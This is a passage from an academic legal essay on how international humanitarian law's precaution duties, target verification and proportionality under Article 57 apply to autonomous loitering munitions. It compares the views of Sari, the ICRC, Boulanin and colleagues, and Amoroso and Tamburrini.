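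Sari is clearest on whether verification must be renewed. Sari argues that it continues until the weapon engages its target, although the weapon itself may carry it out. But Sari's criticism overstates the ICRC's focus on the moment of activation. The ICRC wants the assessment at activation to allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes, but it also says that attackers must keep gathering information during the attack as far as feasible, and that instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions alone.

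Neither the ICRC nor Sari says how old an assessment may be. A drone might survey the district at noon and find the apartment block empty. The crew might then launch at two o'clock, and the munition might strike at four, after the families have come home. The ICRC's answer would depend largely on whether the commander could have foreseen their return. Their return would be easy to foresee if the authorities had lifted an evacuation order that morning, and much harder if the block had stood empty for months. Sari would say that the information was no longer current, but this munition cannot update it. In practice, both arguments favour a shorter search soon after the survey.

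It is also uncertain when the attack begins. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that it might begin when the weapon starts comparing signals with its target profiles, identifies a possible target, or selects one. They think activation is probably the closest equivalent to laying a mine, but allow for an exception if people activate a weapon far from the area it will search. Suppose the munition flies for half an hour before it starts searching, and the crew learns about the families on the way. The crew should call off the attack whether or not it has begun, because they are either still deciding whether to attack or already have a duty to cancel or suspend it. Without a data link, they cannot stop the munition in either case, so its design matters more than the legal answer.

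### Whether a list is clearer than a standard

Sari's list specifies who does what much more precisely than "meaningful human control" does. An order to launch the munition could name the analyst who vouches for the signal, the officer who sets the threshold and the person who checks that the survey is recent. Engineers could test how often the munition picks the right kind of radar. A missing step would be easier to notice before launch and to trace afterwards.

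The list covers only verification, but the problem with the launch beside the apartment block is proportionality. A complete list would also have to divide the proportionality duty and the duty in Article 57(3) to choose, among targets that offer a similar military advantage, the one whose attack endangers civilians least. Sari notes that a weapon may be performing part of the Article 57(3) duty when it ranks several targets. Ranking them only by military value would defeat the rule's purpose of reducing danger to civilians.

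Listing the tasks also does not establish which of them a machine may perform. Sari argues that a machine may perform any part of verification that it can perform as well as the law requires of people. This is itself a general standard, and applying it requires someone to decide what was feasible, how much doubt is acceptable, and whether the military benefit outweighs the humanitarian harm. He criticises states for not specifying which tasks they may delegate, in what circumstances and on what conditions, but he leaves most of the circumstances and conditions to be worked out case by case. Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule that a person normally chooses the target has less support in the text of Article 57, but a commander can follow it without making these judgements.

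Existing law therefore requires people to achieve certain results and holds them answerable for doing so, but does not specify which steps they must take in person. Dividing the duty still makes this question easier, because evidence can settle parts of it. Tests can show whether a receiver matches radar signals better than a person does, but not whether a person should make the legal judgement even if a machine would do it equally well. Boulanin and colleagues found states and experts divided on that second question. Some thought humanitarian law regulates only the effects of an attack, so any combination of people and machines is acceptable if the effects are lawful. Others thought it also requires people to make the judgements themselves.
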